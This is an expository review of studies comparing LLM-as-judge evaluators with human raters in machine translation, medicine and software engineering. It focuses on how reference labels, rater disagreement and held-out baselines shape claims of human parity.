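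But the metrics mostly failed to rank human translations above machine translations, even though the human ones were better. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the systems being ranked, the metrics' average tau with the professionals dropped to 0.12 for German and 0.16 for Chinese, although the metrics could still put the machine translations in roughly the right order. They agreed more closely with WMT's raters, with a tau of about 0.4. Anyone who had used the metrics to check the claim of human parity would have got the wrong answer, despite the metrics having outperformed people at ranking machine translations.

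### People and metrics in one ranking

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) tested whether metrics can beat professionals, not just non-experts, by ranking human raters alongside metrics on seven test sets from 2020 to 2024. For each set, they used the MQM error annotations from one group of professionals as the reference and scored the other human raters and the metrics against it. They kept only segments where the groups shared no raters, because a rater in both groups would agree with themselves and inflate the human score.

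They measured how well an evaluator ranks whole translation systems, allowing for how certain each difference is, and how well it ranks different translations of the same segment.

In 2020, the other MQM professionals ranked first on both measures. From 2022 on, human raters often tied with metrics for the top places or ranked below them. On the 2024 English-to-Spanish set, human raters using ESA scored 80.1% on ranking systems and 63.8% on ranking translations of the same segment, while GEMBA-ESA, a prompted language model, scored 85.7% and 67.7%. The pattern held when Proietti and colleagues used other human raters as the reference.

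Even so, they call a claim of human parity premature. Their segment-level measure seems to favour evaluators that give continuous scores, whereas human raters give whole numbers or count errors. Some of the human ratings may also be bad. On the 2023 German set, most of the human raters ranked systems no better than metrics like BLEU did, although that set had only 145 segments. The source texts may also be so easy for the translation systems that their translations differ only in small points of fluency. On the 2024 set, a program given only the translations, which could reward fluency but not check the meaning against the source, ranked systems about as well as the ESA raters did.

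Proietti and colleagues mainly warn that a metric that now outranks a professional may be a better evaluator, or may be closer to the habits of the people who made the reference labels. With a single reference group, both would produce the same score. They cite a metric from 2024 whose builders reached exceptionally high agreement by optimising it to match the raters themselves. They suggest harder test sets, better annotations, and several ratings per translation so that the reference reflects a consensus.

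WMT's organisers tried harder texts in 2025. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report results for 16 language pairs, with longer source texts that a program had picked for difficulty. They also tested 12 general-purpose language models as judges, with a standard prompt and no examples. The results for pairs with a human reference translation split sharply:

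| Evaluator | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one segment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF (counts shared character sequences) | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Program that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

GPT-4.1 was among the best at judging which system was better overall. At judging which of two translations of a passage was better, it did worse than a formula from 2015 and slightly worse than a program that wasn't given the source text. Lavie and colleagues call the old formulas' strength surprising and don't claim to have explained it. Part of the reason may be that the measure rewards continuous scores, while a language model asked for a score out of 100 tends to repeat a few round numbers. Most of the analysis relies on one set of human ratings because the second set arrived too late.

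LLM judges did worst at locating errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports the 2025 contest's character-level F1, which measures how closely the characters an evaluator highlights match those highlighted in the human reference. The best automated systems scored 9% to 13%. Human annotators scored 47%, which means that they also often disagreed about which text to highlight.

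Help from a model may well improve annotators' labels. In work cited by *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, annotators with AI assistance marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without it, and were more consistent with each other. Without blinding, however, AI-assisted labels are a weaker check on any judge built on a similar model.

Newer judges look stronger. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, describes TransRubric, an evaluator that the models' developers built on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. It scored 0.920 at ranking systems on eight language directions from the 2026 contest, but the texts differ from those of 2025, so the gain over GPT-4.1's 0.849 may not come only from a better judge. The developers also compared TransRubric with ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. It came fourth of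 the eleven, scoring 59.9% against a human average of 54.7%.

The developers note that this comparison may favour the human annotators, since the reference was built from their own scores. That makes TransRubric's agreement with the reference more impressive, but it doesn't answer Proietti and colleagues' question about what a higher rank means.

### Experts and non-experts in other fields

In translation, metrics agreed better with professionals than with weaker raters. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite pattern in JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings of translations, summaries, dialogue, reasoning and other text. Bavaresco and colleagues gave 11 language models the same instructions as the original raters where these were available. On tasks with graded scores, every model correlated better with non-experts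 than with experts. They suggest, in an explanation they call speculative, that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field.

The comparison is also much less controlled than the one in translation, because the experts and non-experts mostly rated different things. In the datasets with graded ratings, non-experts judged things like whether a reply fits a conversation and how good a news summary is, while experts judged things like translations and chains of reasoning. GPT-4o's rank correlation with experts ranged from 0.17 on one set of translations to 0.82 on solutions to school maths problems, so agreement clearly depends a lot on the task. In one safety dataset, experts and crowd workers did rate the same conversations. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd, and across the models,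 agreement wasn't consistently higher with either group. The models disagreed with both groups because they rarely rated anything as safe.

There is no general rule for whether a judge will agree more with experts or non-experts. Careless rating by non-experts adds noise that lowers a judge's agreement with them, but agreement rises if the same fluent writing misleads both them and the judge. The models in JUDGE-BENCH date from 2024, and newer ones may agree better with experts, but this difficulty comes from the raters as much as the models.

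The research organisation RAND avoided the problem by using experts as the reference and scoring non-experts and an automated grader on the same material. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested several ways of prompting a model to apply a rubric. The simplest, one prompt containing the whole rubric, generally worked best. They measured error as the average distance from the expert score, rescaled so that different scoring scales can be compared, with 0 as a perfect match. These are the results for GPT-4.1 with the single prompt:

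| Material | GPT-4.1 | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| School students' persuasive essays | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| Written answers on specialist biology | 0.120 | 0.187 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | not tested |
| Attempts by AI agents to order DNA | 0.038 | not tested |

GPT-4.1's error therefore ranged from 0.038 to 0.134. The "9 to 25 percentage points" in the report's summary is how much the single-prompt method reduced error compared with weaker automated graders.

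The human comparison was, as Dev and colleagues say, a small, preliminary pilot. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 biology answers. In the strictest analysis, which allows for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was 3 percentage points on the essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points on biology, which was not. Three people can't represent non-experts in general, and neither group was a sample of the crowd workers a company might hire. Still, the result supports the modest practical claim that, on material like this, a company shouldn't assume untrained people will grade more accurately than a model that costs over a thousand times less.

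It is harder to judge how close GPT-4.1 came to an expert. The reference for the biology answers was the average of three biologists with doctorates, and the results don't include any one biologist's error against the others. An error of 0.120 could be larger or smaller than a fourth biologist's. That depends on how much experts disagree, and in some fields, including medicine, they disagree a lot.

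## Medicine: when the experts disagree with one another

Physicians often disagree about patients, so we should expect them to disagree about chatbots' answers too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites two examples from diagnosis. Pathologists reading breast biopsies had a concordance of 75%, which fell to 48% for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. Clinicians diagnosing major depression in field trials had a kappa of 0.28. Often, then, there is no single expert verdict for an automated judge of medical answers to match. Researchers have to decide which physician or combination of physicians it should match, and that choice can determine whether the judge looks better or worse than a physician.

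### Where physicians disagree

Much of the evidence comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for the answers, such as telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, and a language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Physicians also made some of these decisions, which other researchers can use to test an automated grader.

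Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of the physicians' decisions, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They gave a pass in 77% of their decisions, and two people passing cases at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is a little under 0.4.

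Borgohain and Mariathas then examined why the verdicts vary. Which physician rated a case accounts for only 2.4% of the variation, so little of it comes from some physicians being harsher than others. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case, or on how a particular physician read it.

That 81.8% includes both disagreement among physicians and differences between good and bad answers on which they agreed, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the answer itself. They mostly read it as disagreement. The disagreement rate allows a rough split between the two. If pairs of raters differ on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or about 0.11, which is 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for harsh and lenient raters leaves about 60 points of disagreement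 over particular cases. The other 22 points or so are differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

Their practical conclusion still holds after this correction. Harshness accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement, so replacing the harshest raters wouldn't reduce it much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting the criteria may not help much either, since the criterion explains only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians split.

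Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agree more within their own specialty, but their test was weak. A language model sorted the cases into specialties, and they then guessed each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases fell into the guessed specialty. Guesses this uncertain could easily hide a real advantage for specialists, so the result doesn't justify ignoring specialty when choosing physicians to grade answers.

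Physicians disagreed most about borderline answers. They split on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half of the verdicts on an answer were passes, compared with 1.9% where more than 94% were. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the same verdicts define both an answer's quality and the disagreement about it, and near-unanimous passes leave little room for a split. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case out of its own quality score, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation.

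The most useful finding concerns the questions. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of them by the kind of uncertainty involved:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| True medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a split with the odds for questions that involve no uncertainty. Missing information more than doubles the odds, while true medical uncertainty leaves them unchanged. One possible reason is that when medicine has no settled answer, physicians can still agree that a good reply admits this. But if a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child without mentioning the child's weight, one physician may want the chatbot to ask for it, while another may accept a list of doses by weight.

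Borgohain and Mariathas suggest closing these gaps in the questions. That would probably reduce disagreement, although the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation. It could also make the benchmark less realistic, because people leave things out. Physicians disagreed more on HealthBench's criteria about seeking context (30%) than on any other group of criteria, and complete questions would leave little context to seek.

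Judges may be too lenient on the same sort of question. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM judges with two clinicians on 50 answers. All four judges passed more answers than the stricter clinician, and the leniency was concentrated on questions that didn't give enough detail to settle the clinical answer. The judges would have seemed less lenient if the more lenient clinician had been the only reference.

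### What two raters can't show

In HealthBench, 94% of cases have exactly two raters, so nearly every disagreement is one against one. Suppose half of all physicians would pass answer A, and 90% would pass answer B. Two physicians chosen at random will split on A 50% of the time and on B 18% of the time, and either split is recorded as one pass and one fail. But a split on A reflects broad disagreement among physicians, while a split on B comes from one physician who read the answer unusually or clicked the wrong button. Ten raters would usually reveal the difference, by dividing about five to five on A and nine to one on B. Unanimous pairs can mislead too, since two physicians will agree about A half the time.

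Having the same physician rate a case twice would also help, but nobody did this in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists who saw the same biopsy again repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbots are similarly inconsistent, some of the disagreement in HealthBench would appear even if the same physician rated each case twice.

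When two physicians split one to one on a case, any verdict the judge gives will match one and contradict the other, so the judge automatically gets half the marks. The labels on these cases can't show whether the judge gave the verdict that most physicians would give.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader, has a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels, with "met" and "not met" weighted equally. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the physicians' disagreement limits this score more than any weakness in the model does, but their own figures suggest that the limit is higher. If every case had two raters, a judge that matched all the unanimous verdicts could score up to about 0.86. The achievable maximum is lower because some pairs agree by luck, but it is impossible to tell how much lower with only two raters per case.

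### Scoring above the physicians

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) chose Google's Gemma-4-31B as the HealthBench grader for the medical models they were building, and tested this grader on the same 29,511 cases. Gemma had a macro F1 of 0.698 against the individual physicians' labels. The physicians had 0.672 when each was scored against the others who had rated the same case.

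This means that Gemma predicts a physician's verdict slightly better than another physician does, which is a good reason to consider it for anyone who would otherwise hire one physician to grade the answers. But Gemma isn't necessarily right more often. Each physician's labels reflect slips and personal habits, so a judge can predict other physicians' verdicts better than any of them by reliably giving the most common verdict, even where that verdict is wrong.

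Matching the physicians' level of agreement is also easier than it sounds. Two physicians agree on about 77.5% of cases. Since a judge gets half marks on the cases where they split, it can reach 77.5% by matching only 85% of their unanimous verdicts, which means contradicting both physicians on one unanimous case in seven. A third physician would probably do the same, so the comparison is a fair test of whether the judge resembles another physician. But the score won't show whether the judge's contradictions include most of the dangerous answers.

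Two graders with similar scores can also produce very different results. GPT-4.1 and Gemma are only 0.011 apart on the physicians' labels. Here are the HealthBench scores that three graders gave to one model, gpt-oss-120b:

| Grader | All conversations | Hard conversations | 34 shared criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

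GPT-4.1 graded a different set of the model's answers, which might explain some of its gap from the others. But Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers and still differ by more than nine points overall.

A difference in coverage probably explains much of this. The physicians' labels cover only 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations, while the full score also uses criteria written for a single conversation. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report that Gemma is stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria and more lenient on the specific ones. They conclude that no single correction can convert one grader's scores into the other's, and they compare models only under the same grader.

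For a second benchmark, the same team took pairs of answers that clinicians had compared and kept only the 576 pairs on which all the raters agreed. Gemma matched the clinicians on 76% of these, or 86% after dropping ties. Disagreement among the clinicians can't explain Gemma's errors here, so this is a more revealing test of the judge, though it covers only the clearer comparisons.

When judging which answer was safer, Gemma agreed with the clinicians about as much as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.311 versus 0.306). Replacing a clinician with Gemma here loses almost nothing, but only because one clinician's opinion was already a poor guide to another's.

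### Matching one physician or matching the panel

Pooled or adjudicated labels contain less noise than a single physician's labels, so an automated judge scores higher against them. Comparing the judge with those labels, but physicians only with each other, therefore favors the judge.

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese healthcare. Two physicians independently graded an answer to each consultation, and a group centred on physician co-authors settled their disagreements. On 911 shared items, the two physicians had an F1 of 0.756 against each other and a kappa of 0.51. All nine LLM judges had a higher F1 against the adjudicated labels, from 0.795 to 0.851.

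Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that adjudication removes some individual variation from the reference. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items. Where they differed, the final label matched one of them, so an average physician matched it on about 75.6 + 12.2 = 88% of items. That is higher than the best judge's 0.851 (F1 and percentage agreement are nearly equal here). The 88% overstates the physicians' performance because their own votes helped to make the labels, but the 75.6% understates it.

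The physicians were also reviewing the criteria while they graded, so they were partly creator-raters.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, collected 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from medical students' flashcards, each with answers from five models. Ten physicians, all co-authors of the study, rated the answers to 200 of the questions without discussing them. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612, while the best of nine LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority rating.

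Philipp and colleagues also held out each physician in turn and compared that person with the majority of the other nine. The average was 0.709, slightly above Gemini's score. Gemini would appear to beat the physicians comfortably if it were compared with 0.612 instead. The next-best judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, scored 0.616, which is just above 0.612 but well below 0.709.

Even the held-out baseline doesn't account for abstentions, which are rare among judges. Raters could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained. The kappas exclude abstentions, so a judge's kappa doesn't fall when it gives a confident verdict on an answer that a physician would have passed to a colleague.

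The average also hides bias in models' ratings of their own answers. Philipp and colleagues compared five models' ratings of their own answers with ratings of the same answers by models from other families. Four of the five rated their own answers higher than the other models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Qwen3-4B rated its own 4 points lower. A bias of this size could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models even if the judge agreed well with physicians overall.

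For the other 3,600 questions, two physicians rated each set of answers, and the tenth physician voted when there was no majority. This happened for 2,770 of 18,000 answers, or 15%, and the tenth physician's vote settled most of them. This is a sensible way to save physicians' time, but one person largely decided the labels on the most contested answers.

### Three chief physicians and an acceptance rule

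In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked their judge against three chief physicians who had played no part in writing the rubrics. The benchmark, in Chinese, includes 365 real laboratory reports for models to interpret. For the check, the researchers drew 159 reports at random, three for each of 53 conditions, and took one model's answers to them. The physicians decided whether the answers met each of 1,296 criteria, without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's.

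The judge, gpt-oss-120b, had a macro F1 of 0.930 (95% confidence interval 0.915 to 0.945) against the physicians' majority vote. The three physicians scored 0.883, 0.913 and 0.918, with a mean of 0.904. Zhao and colleagues scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. This gives the same label as a majority vote of three, so the judge and the physicians were scored against references of much the same quality.

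Zhao and colleagues would accept the judge if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores or if its confidence interval included the physicians' mean.

Both conditions are easy to meet. The lower quartile of three scores is either the lowest (0.883) or halfway between the lowest and the middle one (0.898), depending on the formula. A judge scoring 0.90 would therefore meet the first condition even though two of the three physicians scored higher. A judge scoring 0.89 would meet the second, because an interval of about 0.015 on each side would just reach 0.904.

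The second condition is also easier to meet with a small sample. With a quarter as many reports, the interval would be roughly twice as wide, and a judge with 0.875 could pass despite scoring below every physician. A better rule would require the bottom of the interval to be above a fixed threshold. The actual judge would have passed that test too, since the bottom of its interval, 0.915, is above the physicians' mean. The weak rule didn't affect the result here, but it would be a poor one for other researchers to copy.

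The overall figure combines several kinds of criteria:

| What the criterion checks | Judge | Physicians' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant findings | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Calculating clinical indices | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Naming the applicable evidence | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Spotting serious errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |

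The judge scored below the physicians' mean only on serious errors, where its mistakes matter most because a single serious error reduces a model's score for the whole report to zero. The published scores imply that the judge and the majority both flagged the same 14 serious errors and disagreed about six others. That is too few cases to show whether the judge is worse than a physician at spotting serious errors or as good.

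The check also used answers from only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and physicians' agreement can vary with whose answers they grade. *ClinConsensus* (2026), another Chinese medical benchmark, had two groups of physicians grade answers from 23 model runs. One group had 90 members, mostly residents, and the other had 45, mostly attending physicians. The groups agreed poorly (an F1 below 0.6) on 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but on more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The physicians' mean of 0.904 and the judge's score might both have been quite different with another model's answers.

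### How much the rubric decides

The chief physicians agreed with one another much more than the HealthBench physicians did, probably partly because of the type of criterion. Zhao and colleagues had physicians break each expected answer into the smallest parts that could be scored separately. It is easier to agree on whether an answer calculated an index correctly than on whether it sought enough context.

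But narrow criteria move the difficult judgements to whoever writes the rubric. For example, Zhao and colleagues' criteria on evidence require an answer to name a source, often a Chinese guideline, although the prompts never asked for one. As they acknowledge, a model can reach the right conclusion about a patient and still lose these points. Even if a judge and three chief physicians agree perfectly that the source is missing, their agreement doesn't show that its absence matters to the patient.

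Hisada and colleagues found a clearer example when they compared their adapted criteria with a plain machine translation. In one consultation about chest pain, the translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers met it, but 48 met the adapted criterion, which required Japan's number. A physician and an LLM judge could both have followed the translated criterion exactly, agreed on all 54 failures, and been wrong about 48 of them. Some errors were already in the original rubrics. One rubric both awarded and deducted points for stopping the same medication.

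At the other extreme, raters get no rubric and just choose the better answer. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers in their own fields, with 25 questions per field. LLM judges agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64% of the time. GPT-4 had earlier agreed with human raters on MT-Bench 85% of the time, excluding ties.

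Szymanski and colleagues argued for specialists because lay people may miss inaccuracies or fail to see why a dietary restriction or a mental health protocol matters. If so, an LLM judge could agree with ordinary users about which diet plan is better and still choose one that a dietitian would reject. The study's questions also covered suicide and bipolar disorder, where a warm and fluent answer may appeal more to a lay reader than to a psychologist.

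Newer judges can do much better, but not consistently. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested judges on five clinical tasks, and no off-the-shelf model matched the physicians' agreement with one another on all five. On a set of emergency cases, Claude agreed with physicians' scores 91% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 88% of the time. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, and Claude and GPT-5 only 28% to 30%. A hospital that validated Claude on the emergency cases and then used it on the diagnostic ones would have had a judge that disagreed with physicians more than two-thirds of the time.

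## Software engineering: giving humans and judges the same test

Programmers attach a short note, called a commit message, to each change they make to shared code. A good one explains what changed and why. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, had six experienced programmers rate messages on both points, then tested whether GPT-4 could do the rating instead. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the six raters' average on "what" and 0.78 on "why". Correlations between pairs of raters were similar, all above 0.6, so Zeng and colleagues credited GPT-4 with "human-level proficiency".

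But GPT-4 and the raters took different tests, as in some of the medical studies. GPT-4 had to match the average of six people's ratings, while each rater had to match one other person's. One person's slips and habits aren't averaged out, so a rater exactly as good as GPT-4 would have looked worse.

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the ratings from three software engineering studies, including the one on commit messages, to measure how much this mismatch matters. Their results are directly relevant to the parity argument that followed MT-Bench.

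### The raw gap and the matched gap

Suppose people mark answers as pass or fail, and each person matches the verdict most people would give on 80% of answers. If their errors are independent, two of them agree on 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 68% of answers. The majority verdict of five people matches the verdict most people would give on 94% of answers. A judge exactly as good as each person, also at 80%, agrees with the majority of five on about 77% of answers.

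The judge is no better than any of the people, although it seems to be nine points ahead of them. A sixth person compared with the same five agrees with their majority 77% of the time, as the judge does, so the lead disappears.

He and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha instead of percentages and define two gaps:

$$\text{raw gap} = \alpha_{\text{people}} - \alpha_{\text{judge}}$$

$$\text{matched gap} = \alpha_{\text{held-out}} - \alpha_{\text{judge}}$$

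Here $\alpha_{\text{people}}$ is the agreement among individual raters, and $\alpha_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's agreement with the pooled label, which is the median of all the raters' scores. To compute the held-out human baseline, $\alpha_{\text{held-out}}$, the researchers pair each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores and calculate one alpha from all the pairs. The gap is positive when people have the higher alpha and negative when the judge does.

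If half the answers in the example deserve a pass, alpha is 0.36 between two people and 0.53 between the judge and the majority of five. The raw gap is 0.36 − 0.53 = −0.17, which favours the judge. The matched gap is 0.53 − 0.53 = 0.

As a second check, He and colleagues drop the pooled label and treat the judge as one more rater. They compare the judge's average agreement with each person to the average agreement between pairs of people.

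### Three sets of ratings

Software engineers can sometimes do without human raters because they can run code to see whether it works. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, used test results as the reference for one part of their study and found that GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong programs as correct. Tests can also be bad references. In the benchmark they started from, an empty or dummy function passed the tests for 26 of 230 Java problems, so they excluded those problems. They needed human raters for the other part of the study, because no test can show whether a description of a program is clear.

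That part produced the first of the three sets of ratings, covering 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions. The original programmers wrote some of the summaries and five language models wrote the rest. Nine people with master's degrees in computing rated them, three per summary, from 1 to 5 for content adequacy (whether the summary has the right information), conciseness and fluency. Crupi and colleagues had planned to use an older set of more than 6,000 evaluations, but dropped it partly because its raters had an alpha of only about 0.2 on content adequacy. Their own raters, working from detailed guidelines, reached 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python.

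The second set is the 400 commit messages written by developers. All six of Zeng and colleagues' volunteers rated each one from 0 to 4, after rating a pilot batch and discussing their differences. They could also look through the project's code and history, which may have helped them judge whether a message gave the real reason for a change. GPT-4's prompt contained only the message and the code changes. However, GPT-4 had the advantage that its score was an average of three runs, while each person rated a message only once. A matched baseline doesn't correct for either difference.

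The third set has 124 Java snippets, which nine computer science students rated for readability from 1 to 5. Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues had tested ten models on these and other snippets in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025). The students barely agreed, with an alpha of 0.23. Some of this disagreement is taste, but raters may also be inconsistent, since *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the ratings in the available readability data were self-contradictory.

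He and colleagues took the judge that each original study had reported as its best: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They then sorted the items by how far people disagreed about them:

| Material | Raters per item | Close agreement | Some disagreement | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries (range across criteria and languages) | 3 | 30–64% | 33–60% | 3–12% |
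| Commit messages, "what" | 6 | 8.5% | 46.5% | 45% |
| Commit messages, "why" | 6 | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| Code readability | 9 | 48% | 45% | 7% |

The rows can't be compared with one another because each uses a different rule for what counts as contested. A summary is contested only if all three scores are different. A commit message is contested if its highest and lowest scores are at least two points apart, and a snippet if fewer than three of the nine students gave the median score. Scores of 5, 5 and 3 would count as some disagreement under the first rule and as contested under the second. Six raters are also more likely than three to include one who gives an unusual score. The table does show that a single agreement figure for any of these benchmarks mixes clear items with many that raters disagreed on.

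### What the matched baseline changes

Over all items, each judge did worse than a held-out person:

| Material and criterion | People with each other | Held-out person with the others' median | Judge with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content adequacy | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Python summaries, content adequacy | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
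| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Python summaries, fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, "why" | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In seven of the nine rows, the judge was behind even on the unfair comparison. The matched baseline reverses the other two. On readability, Mistral Large seemed to beat people by 0.28 to 0.23, but a held-out student scored 0.40. That new gap isn't statistically significant with only 124 snippets, so there is no longer evidence that the model was better, but no proof that the students were. On "why", GPT-4's lead of 0.75 to 0.69 became a deficit of 0.03.

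The change is larger for the 200 contested "why" ratings. GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median, while people had only 0.40 with one another, a lead of 0.24 when calculated before rounding. A held-out person scored 0.57, so GPT-4's lead shrinks to 0.06, which is not significant. GPT-4 still predicted the panel's view of these messages about as well as another programmer did.

The same model was far behind on "what". *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) concluded that judges could potentially replace people in certain software engineering tasks. Such a claim may be too broad even for a single task, because with the same messages and raters, the model was near parity on one criterion and far behind on the other.

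Judges may fall short of human raters partly because they are consistently stricter or more lenient than people, which lowers alpha but not a rank correlation. GPT-4's rank correlation on "what" was 0.65 and its alpha was 0.41, although the two figures also use slightly different pooled labels. Ouédraogo and colleagues found that models were more lenient than people on readability, rating 65% of all snippets as readable compared with 44% for people. The volunteers who rated commit messages had discussed how to use the scale, which would have brought their scores closer together.

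Comparing the judge with individual raters gives much the same result as the matched baseline. People were ahead in all nine rows, by 0.04 to 0.31, and the confidence interval included zero only for readability.

Judges can pass a test like this. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change in group deliberation, had four people label the stance of 40 statements. The researchers held out each person in turn and checked whether that person or a language model came closer to the average of the other three. The model was closer in 36 of the 160 comparisons and the person in 10, with 114 ties. The comparisons overlap, but the model also led when the researchers counted each statement once, by 21 to 4 with 15 ties. The alternative annotator test, a formal procedure for deciding whether a model may replace a rater, also holds out one person at a time.

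### Choosing items because people disagreed

Splitting a benchmark by how much people agree was not He and colleagues' idea. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, had done it with several datasets. In one, five people read each of about 10,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to match them:

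| Sentence pairs | People with each other | Claude 3 Sonnet with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Most disputed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judges appeared to match humans on average because they did worse on clear cases and much better on disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues argued that the lead on disputed cases was an illusion, and showed in a simulation that random labels can also produce such a lead.

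As a simpler example, suppose a researcher keeps only the answers on which two people gave opposite verdicts. The two people agree with each other on 0% of those answers, while a coin toss always matches one of them, so its agreement with the two averages 50%. The coin looks better than a person only because the researcher selected the answers using the two people's verdicts and not the coin's.

Elangovan et al. mostly compared the judge's agreement with the majority to people's agreement with each other, although for one dataset they also plotted how well a single person matched the majority. He et al. added a held-out baseline for every group of items. They also controlled for selection, which remains in the baseline because the held-out person's own score helped put the item in the contested group.

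The controls matter most for the content adequacy of code summaries. Only 23 Java and 68 Python summaries were contested on this criterion. On these, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, compared with 0.02 and −0.02 for held-out people. The matched gap was −0.43 in both languages and statistically significant. Without the controls, one could reasonably conclude that the model was better than people at judging difficult summaries.

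He and colleagues then repeated the test with a human rating in place of the judge's. They used each of the three human ratings in turn as the judge's, and used the other two to decide which summaries were contested and to supply the human baseline. The human "judge" beat the human baseline by about as much as GPT-4-turbo had, with gaps of −0.48 in Java and −0.39 in Python. Choosing the summaries by disagreement was enough to produce this lead, which can't come from greater skill because the same ratings were on both sides of the comparison.

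GPT-4-turbo's gaps on the same summaries, against the same pairs of raters, were −0.26 and −0.30. The baseline is the same, so a third person agreed with the two raters more closely than GPT-4-turbo did, by 0.22 in Java and 0.09 in Python. He et al. conclude, more cautiously, that the original lead is not evidence of superhuman judging.

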